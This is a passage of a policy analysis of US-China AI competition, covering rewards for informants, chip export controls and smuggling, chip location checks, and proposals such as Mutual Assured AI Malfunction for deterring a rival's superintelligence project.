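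A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees of AI companies who report security flaws, lawbreaking or serious dangers, but would not pay them. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It could help a government enforce rules on its own laboratories, where employees mainly fear losing their jobs.

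### Rewards that need no fine

Rewards for Justice, a State Department programme that began in 1984, pays informants from public funds, so the Secretary of State can reward them even if no court convicts anyone and the United States recovers no money. The programme has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. It first sought information about terrorism, and now also covers election interference, cyberattacks directed by foreign governments, and some of the networks that finance North Korea's weapons programmes.

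In 2003 an Iraqi informant received $30 million for revealing where Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay, were hiding. American soldiers who already occupied the city killed both men in a raid. In 1995 an informant in Pakistan received $2 million for information that led to Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier. Pakistani and American agents arrested him. In both cases the reward paid for a location, and the raid or arrest was carried out by forces that had power there.

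The United States has no such power in China. In March 2025 the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about people linked to i-Soon, a Chinese company that American prosecutors accused of hacking for the Chinese government. An informant could tell American officials who gave the orders and how the hackers worked, which might help protect American networks. But the suspects could remain safe as long as they stayed in China and its government wanted to protect them.

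The law behind Rewards for Justice lists the subjects on which the State Department may buy information. Frontier AI research as such is not on the list, so Congress would probably have to add it. The law also bars payments to foreign officials who provide information as part of their official duties, but this should not exclude a scientist who secretly reports on a government employer.

### Informants inside a foreign government's laboratory

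An informant inside a Chinese state laboratory could expect nothing from a share of a fine, because the laboratory would ignore the fine, but a $10 million reward from public funds would be worth the full $10 million. The laboratory would lose no money in either case.

In the pause-or-race table, information affects the rival's choice only if it can lead to a penalty. Suppose A has paused and threatens to respond to proof of B's research with a trade measure that would lower B's payoff by 2.5 units. B thinks A is 90 per cent likely to carry out the threat once it has proof. If rewards raise the chance of detection from 25 to 50 per cent, B's expected penalty rises from about 0.56 to 1.13 units. B gains 1 unit by racing alone, so the increase is just enough to make pausing the better choice.

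This also assumes that B is hiding its research. Alibaba has announced its plan to build superintelligence, so nobody needs to pay an informant to discover it. Rewards would be more useful if China had agreed to stop and the United States suspected a secret laboratory. Informants could also reveal how far a known project had advanced, which would help a government decide whether it could safely pause. But the information might be alarming, and it could speed up a race or, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, lead competitors to take fewer safety precautions.

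The United States would also struggle to verify the tips it paid for. In a fraud case, investigators can demand documents and the defendant can challenge the evidence in court, but neither safeguard exists for a secret laboratory abroad. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and American leaders used his claims to justify the 2003 invasion. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied. He had been seeking asylum, not a cash reward, but a large reward would give others a similar motive to lie. A false report about a secret AI project could lead a government to abandon a pause that its rival was keeping.

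A genuine informant risks much more than unemployment. Espionage can carry the death penalty in China. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former engineer at a research institute who had sold secrets to foreign spies. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen of the Central Intelligence Agency's sources between 2010 and 2012. China also pays its own informants. Under rules from 2022, citizens can earn more than 100,000 yuan, about $15,000 at the time, for reporting threats to national security. That is far less than an American reward, but a colleague who turns in an informant can collect it without leaving the country or risking prison.

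Raising the reward would do little about this. Ten million dollars is already more than 30 years of the $300,000 a year that the researcher in the earlier example gained from frontier work. Such a person most needs a way to leave the country with their relatives before anyone notices the leak. Rewards for Justice can offer relocation, but American officials cannot simply get a family out of Beijing. Someone who has already left China, or who works for a supplier in another country, can report much more safely.

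Suppliers are also easier to punish, as the Megaspeed listing showed. An informant who exposed a supplier could force a Chinese laboratory to find its chips elsewhere, even though no American court could have punished the laboratory directly.

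## Export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt any country has made to limit another country's AI development. They are meant to keep Chinese laboratories short of the processors used to train and run large models. American officials enforce them against the companies that make, ship and rent out those processors. The controls do not punish Chinese researchers or require the Chinese government to stop anything.

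### What the rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China has required a licence. The earlier rule covered only chips that also exchanged data quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The 2023 revision covered the H800 too, and Nvidia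 then offered China the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss those. The foreign direct product rule covers them by applying American licensing to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make a chip with a TPP of 10,000, and a Malaysian company wants to sell it to a buyer in Shanghai. The sale needs a licence from Washington, even though the chip has never been in the United States and neither company is American. The chip remains under the rule even if a foreign company builds it into a server, as the National Law Review's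 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The rule reaches this far because advanced chip factories depend on American machines and software. TSMC would lose far more by giving those up than by refusing some Chinese customers. But to comply, a factory has to know whom it is supplying. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for AI chips that ended up with Huawei, which was already under American restrictions. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

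### How the rules changed

BIS has mostly tightened the controls as companies found ways around them. In December 2024 it added two more foreign direct product rules and restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS intended the rules to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

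Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China stopped in April 2025, and three months later the administration let them resume, as Becher (2025) reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences for the best chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though some officials denied that the gap existed.

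Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the general threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips in one data centre to run experiments or serve customers, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

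The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company or has an American parent. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's statement that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

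### The reopening of H200 sales

While BIS was closing these routes, Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and its TPP is more than six times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS began to judge each application for such sales separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would charge a 25 per cent tariff on them.

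Nvidia and AMD asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data described in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. BIS approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted and all 150,000 that Tencent wanted. The checks on buyers were not always convincing. *The New York Times* visited the address of an approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026).

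Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing limited imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

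$2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, less than a tenth of the number approved. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, unless it includes chips Nvidia had not yet counted as sold. Either way, the Chinese government did more than the American government to keep approved H200s out of the mainland in 2026.

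### Smuggling

Most of the smuggling cases involve false paperwork and a route through a third country.

| Case | Goods |
|---|---|
| Singapore, charges in February 2025 | Servers worth $390 million, whose buyers allegedly lied about who would use them |
| Florida, charges in November 2025 | 400 A100 chips allegedly exported; agents stopped 50 H200s and ten computers containing H100s |
| Texas, guilty plea made public in December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, which a company exported or tried to export |

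The largest alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. It also rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes. Renting could let a Chinese laboratory use chips in Malaysia without smuggling them into China.

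Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on H20 sales. If the middle estimate is about right, the H200 licences that BIS approved in roughly six months covered about six times as many chips as smugglers moved in all of 2024. Licensing decisions can therefore affect China's chip supply more than catching smugglers does.

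### Checking where chips are

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. A chip-tracking proposal was still before the Senate in November 2026, according to Global News.

In one method of checking a chip's location, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because networks add delays, and a chip without an internet connection can't reply at all. Regular checks would at least show inspectors which chips had stopped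 replying.

Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025. A location check would not reveal who was renting a chip, so it would complement the November rule but could not replace it. Location checks could also discourage legal purchases. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, and Nvidia denied that it could.

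### Whether Chinese research slowed

Chinese frontier research continued under the export controls. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, both released in 2026, were only months behind the best American models. It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies would have done better without the controls.

People at Chinese AI companies have said that a shortage of computing power limits their research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more of theirs to the next generation of research. Executives who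 want more chips have some reason to complain, but Lin was explaining why he thought a Chinese company was unlikely to overtake the Americans within a few years, which he would not say to impress investors.

The shortage also changed what Chinese researchers worked on. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published many of the methods that let it use so few. Nvidia had sold the H800 to China legally under the first version of the rules, although V3 is often cited as evidence that the controls failed. American companies could also use DeepSeek's methods on many more chips.

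A second response was to make chips at home. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion article by Muhammad Amir for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that within a year of the controls the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. That effort began before the controls, since analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in July 2022, three months before the first rule. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, and James describes Chinese manufacturers taking over the home market. However, two governments have largely removed the main competitor from that market, so a company could dominate it and still make too few chips for frontier training. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

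Chinese companies also copied American models, which chip controls do little to prevent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic competes with all three, but OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

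The controls probably slowed Chinese research and certainly redirected some of it. They may have preserved an American lead in the short run while making China less dependent in the long run, so supporters and critics of the controls can each be right about a different period. Beijing seems to care more about the long run, since it restricted imports of the H200, a chip that Chinese companies wanted, and accepted slower progress to build up domestic suppliers.

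### How a chip shortage affects catch-up time

Comparing AI models reveals little about the effect of controls because, in Gan's model, a follower learns more from the leader as the gap between them widens. In the earlier example, the follower was six months behind and made 16.7 units of progress a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. Suppose controls cut its own research by a quarter, to 2.55 units. The gap would widen until extra diffusion made up the loss, at about 106 units, or a lead of 6.4 months instead of six. That change is too small to detect from test results. But if the leader halted, the follower would need about 14 months to catch up instead of 12, because it would rely increasingly on its weakened research.

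Gan derives a rule for small changes. If controls cut the follower's own research by a small fraction, catch-up time grows by that fraction of the lead. If they cut diffusion instead, it grows by that fraction of catch-up time minus the lead. Suppose catch-up time is 12 months. With a six-month lead, the two cuts add the same amount. With an eight-month lead, a 10 per cent cut in the follower's research adds about 0.8 months, while a 10 per cent cut in diffusion adds 0.4. With a four-month lead, the two figures are reversed. A leader with a short lead and a long catch-up time therefore gains more from protecting its secrets than from restricting chips.

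The table below shows the results of larger cuts in Gan's full model. The last column shows the chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it can without falling behind, does safety research during the pause, and ends the danger from both countries by finishing first.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
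| Own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Slowing the follower's research by 25 per cent would require cutting its chips by about 44 per cent, because research speed in the model grows only with the square root of computing power. The leader would gain a month and a half. Gan leaves out what the controls would cost and whether a government could achieve such cuts. The lower risk in the last column also depends on the leader using the extra time to pause, since a leader that keeps racing gets only a slightly safer position in the race.

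### Whether less computing power means less safety

A laboratory short of chips also has to decide what to give up. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power, needs 80 to stay competitive and spends the other 20 on safety. If it loses 15 units and still wants to stay competitive, it has five left for safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm can find it worthwhile to race even if the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a rival's catastrophe would harm it whether or not it took part. Each firm spends a larger share on speed as the number of competitors grows. When there are few competitors, however, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can spend more on both safety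 and speed. A limit on computing power can then make the race more dangerous.

This result is limited evidence against chip controls, even though a race between the United States and China has few competitors. The model covers firms under a common government and a limit that applies to all of them, whereas chip controls weaken a single rival. It also leaves out governments' military aims. The result does point to a danger that Gan's calculation misses, because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at a fixed rate, however few chips it has. If Chinese laboratories responded to a shortage by cutting safety work, chip controls would reduce risk by less than the table above shows.

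### Chinese countermeasures

Controls also cost the country that imposes them. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Chinese retaliation, which relies on China's control of minerals, has cost other industries more than it has cost the chip companies.

In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after BIS announced that month's chip rules. Rare earths gave China much more power, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply and manufacturers need them for magnets in cars, weapons and machinery. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven of them in response to American tariffs, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

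The clearest exchange over export controls came in autumn 2025. In September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they owned at least half. On 9 October China announced rules modelled on the American ones. A product made outside China would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, and China would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each government suspended its new rule for a year.

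China's restriction changed an American policy within weeks because China had said what it objected to and could offer to lift the restriction in return. The United States has had chip controls in place for four years without getting any limit on Chinese AI research, but it has not made such a limit a condition for lifting them.

The fear of retaliation also weakens enforcement. The Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed over how soon to act against Megaspeed. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reported that Trump defended the delay by saying earlier action could have caused tension with China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect the country's interests after the November rule.

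### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond chips and suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. According to Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Anthropic said the vulnerability that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

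The government had more control over these models than it has over chips, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. But the order also cut off American users, and it could not affect models that Chinese companies had built themselves. Against a rival, it would mainly slow distillation, which requires access to the original model. A lasting measure would require companies to exclude Chinese laboratories without excluding everyone else, and Anthropic's complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that this is difficult.

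### Denial and deterrence

Chip controls are a policy of denial, which reduces what a rival is able to do, whatever it wants. Deterrence changes what a rival chooses by making one option worse for it than another. China cannot end chip controls by pausing its frontier research, so the controls give it no reason to pause.

The pause-or-race table shows the difference. Suppose A has paused, and its chip controls cost B 1.5 units.

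| A's controls | B's payoff if it pauses | B's payoff if it races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| In force whatever B does | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| In force only while B races | 3 | 2.5 |

Unconditional controls that hurt B equally whether it races or pauses leave racing better by 1 unit. In practice, they might hurt B more when it races, since it would have more use for the chips. If they reduce B's payoff by 1.5 units when it races and 0.7 when it pauses, B gets 2.5 by racing and 2.3 by pausing, so it still races. If A promises to lift the controls when B pauses, the same controls make pausing the better choice.

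That promise works only if A has stopped too. If A is racing, B gets 0 by pausing and 0.5 by racing under the conditional controls. The United States restricts China while speeding up its own development, so China would get its worst outcome if it paused in exchange for an end to the controls. The United States designed the controls to win a race. They could support a mutual halt, but only if the United States joined the halt and tied the controls to it.

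Denying a rival chips might even make that agreement harder to reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with the winner taking everything and uncertainty at 0.1, a state that is level with its rival joins a mutual pause once the cost of a catastrophe, C, exceeds about 1.6. If controls left it 0.2 behind, it would join only above 3.6, because it would have little chance of winning a slow and careful contest. If the controls also halved the speed it could gain by racing, the threshold would fall to about 2.1. A rival is therefore least likely to agree when controls have put it behind without reducing how much it can speed up by racing.

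The United States would also have to persuade China that relief from the controls would last. Since April 2025, Washington has blocked sales of the H20, allowed them again, approved sales of the H200 and restricted rented chips. None of these decisions depended on whether China was holding back its frontier research, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect the next change to be unrelated to their conduct too.

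Lifting the controls would have a drawback during a pause as well. A follower with more chips could catch up faster if it secretly resumed its research, leaving the leader less time to discover the breach and respond. Keeping the controls preserves that time but removes much of the follower's reward for joining. Both uses of the controls will become less effective as Chinese manufacturers improve, because China will need American chips less and the United States will know less about how many chips China has.

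## Threats to sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme

Unlike the American chip controls, a threat to attack only if China crossed a known line could give China a reason to stop its frontier research. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They reasoned that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence able to dominate it. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, and the threats would deter both from seeking dominance.

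The responses they describe escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM is partly a forecast, which Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, summarises as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone gets superintelligence, and will use force to prevent it. MAIM is also a proposal for making that situation less dangerous through inspections, talks about red lines, and building data centres far enough from cities that an attack would not kill civilians. One can accept the forecast and still doubt that the proposal would help.

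### How much damage a threat has to promise

In the pause-or-race table, a state whose rival has paused gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing too. Suppose A has paused and threatens to disable B's project, and let *s* be the chance that the project ends that way. A has to see the project in time, decide to attack and succeed, so *s* is the product of three probabilities. If a successful attack destroys the project and nothing else, B is back at 3, and racing is worth

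4(1 − *s*) + 3*s* = 4 − *s*.

That is more than 3 unless the attack is certain to happen and to succeed. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the same objection, arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). Such a state might as well continue the project.

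To deter B, the attack has to do further damage. If it costs B an extra *D*, pausing becomes the better choice when

*s*(1 + *D*) > 1.

When *s* is one half, *D* has to exceed 1. If A has an 80 per cent chance of spotting the project in time, a 50 per cent chance of going through with the attack and a 50 per cent chance of success, *s* is 0.2 and *D* has to exceed 4, the full difference between B's best and worst payoffs in the table. If A demanded that B stop while A kept racing, the extra damage would have to be twice as large, because B would get 0 by giving in.

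David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion from military theory in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state can deter a rival by convincing it that its project will fail, or by threatening a loss that would outweigh success. Abecassis considers the first method more stable but doubts that sabotage could make failure likely enough. If he is right, MAIM would have to rely on threatening losses, which would carry a greater risk of war.

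Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a more modest aim than deterring a bid for dominance, although they also doubt that any state would persist against the response they describe. Protecting the data centres also lowers *s*, which weakens the threat, but they give this effect less weight.

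### Seeing the project and knowing where the line is

The attacker first has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives reasons to doubt that it would. Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see, and American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, at any of a dozen or more laboratories. The spying that MAIM relies on could also help a state steal its rival's methods, which would speed up the race.

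Arnold worries about false alarms as much as missed signs. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose five of every 100 large AI projects abroad are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They would flag four dangerous projects and nine or ten harmless ones. About 70 per cent of attacks based on those warnings would therefore hit harmless projects.

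Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that states would be afraid anyway, but a government that has announced it will attack on warning is under more pressure to act on a doubtful warning. They propose starting with small responses and using the threat of sabotage to negotiate inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line needs the inspections before it can make the threat.

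The line that would trigger an attack is hard to draw. Hendrycks and Khoja would place it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Abecassis objects that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He also fears that waiting until research is fully automated may leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the interval between automated research and superintelligence at months to years.

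Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody has said exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example gives limited support for a red line on AI research, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, and everyone would notice a national blackout, while fully automated research could begin inside a company without any outward sign. Abecassis prefers an earlier line that outsiders could monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That line would prevent most frontier research, including work that MAIM would allow.

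### Whether the attack would work and whether anyone would order it

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have poor security. Protecting a project would take a lot of time and effort and make its developer much less competitive.

Abecassis replies that sabotage can disrupt a programme without stopping it. Developers watch a model's progress closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. The hardware is also spread across sites run by different organisations. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample. Players in a game also risk nothing, so the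 games are weak evidence of how real governments would respond to an attack.

A state able to sabotage a rival's AI programme might still hold back because the attack would be hard to justify. Rehman and his colleagues call a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes, but for now a government that bombed a data centre would have to explain why a rival's software development justified an act of war.

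Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and in joint criticism with Delaney, also doubts that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them, because that is their job. But preparing an attack commits a government to very little. A leader would still have to order it while expecting retaliation, possibly from a nuclear power.

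Fear of an attack could also make one more likely. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike as soon as it believes its rival is close to superintelligence, and so wants to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a known ladder of responses would slow this spiral by giving both sides chances to stop. They also warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project by other means.

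### Why a rival might attack a leader that means no harm

A state leading in AI that has no intention of dominating others would still have to convince its rivals of this, because they might otherwise attack before it became too strong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do so. The restraint they discuss is a commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty even if American AI became powerful enough to overwhelm them. It does not mean halting research. They doubt that AI will give any country such an advantage, but a rival might still attack because it fears that outcome.

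A promise made today binds a government only if it still has reasons to keep it later. A state that no longer risked retaliation would have lost most of those reasons. Its leaders might also be replaced, or the prospect of dominance might change their minds.

Patell and Guest model this as a game between A, the leader, and B, its rival. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, which reduces its payoff by *m*. B then decides whether to attack, which would reduce each side's payoff by *c*. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. If A uses it, an aggressive A gains *V*, a restrained A gains nothing, and B loses *L*, which is greater than *c*. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

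Without a signal, B attacks if the chance that A is aggressive, multiplied by *L*, exceeds *c*. With *L* at 100 and *c* at 20, B attacks if it thinks that chance is above 20 per cent. If B also thinks A has only a 50 per cent chance of ever gaining the advantage, it attacks only if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 40 per cent. Patell and Guest are hopeful largely because of this kind of uncertainty, since the United States would then need only to make its rivals somewhat more confident.

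### What makes the signal believable

Patell and Guest compare signals according to when A pays.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever A does later | Money spent on a gesture of goodwill | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | A long-term programme that A cannot cancel | No |
| Tied hands | Only if A breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be costly to break | Yes, if *m* is at least *V* |
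| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if A keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if *m* is at least *V* |

A large sacrifice made in advance does not prove that a government will be restrained. Suppose the gain from dominance, *V*, is 50 and the loss from being attacked, *c*, is 20. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 70, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain 50 from dominance. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, and still abuse its power afterwards.

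The penalty must therefore fall on a government that breaks its word, and be at least as large as the gain from doing so. Both types of government then make the promise and keep it, so B never learns which type it faces but does not need to. Patell and Guest find an exception in which the promise reveals A's type. It requires a penalty of more than *V* + *c*, or 70 in the example, and an aggressive government that dislikes leaving its advantage unused more than it dislikes war. That government would refuse to make the promise and B would attack it, so the signal would identify the aggressor without preventing war.

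A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a dominant United States. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. But the chips might be worth little to a state about to achieve dominance, which might also be able to seize them before they were destroyed.

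Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force. This would add an obstacle, though perhaps a small one, since the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems or weapons that were incapable of a first strike. A rival would then have to verify that those limits worked, that the United States had no secret systems without them, and that the limited systems would not help build successors that lacked them.

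In an appendix, Patell and Guest show that a promise can fail if a restrained A might later become aggressive. B attacks when the chance of that change, *p*, is greater than *c*/*L*, which is again 20 per cent in the example. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would prevent this, because in their solution even an aggressive government then keeps its word. The promise could still fail if later leaders value dominance at more than the penalty.

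Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence at all, so their proposal relies on threats. But threats also require assurances, because B has no reason to give up its project under threat if it expects A to finish its own and dominate B anyway. A mutual halt would make A's assurance easier to believe, because A would have to break the halt before it could abuse an advantage, and B might notice in time.

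### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than like nuclear deterrence, because it relies on attacking early instead of retaliating. There is good evidence about what such attacks achieve.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a nuclear weapon. International inspectors had visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s, but discovered the extent of the secret work only after the 1991 Gulf War.

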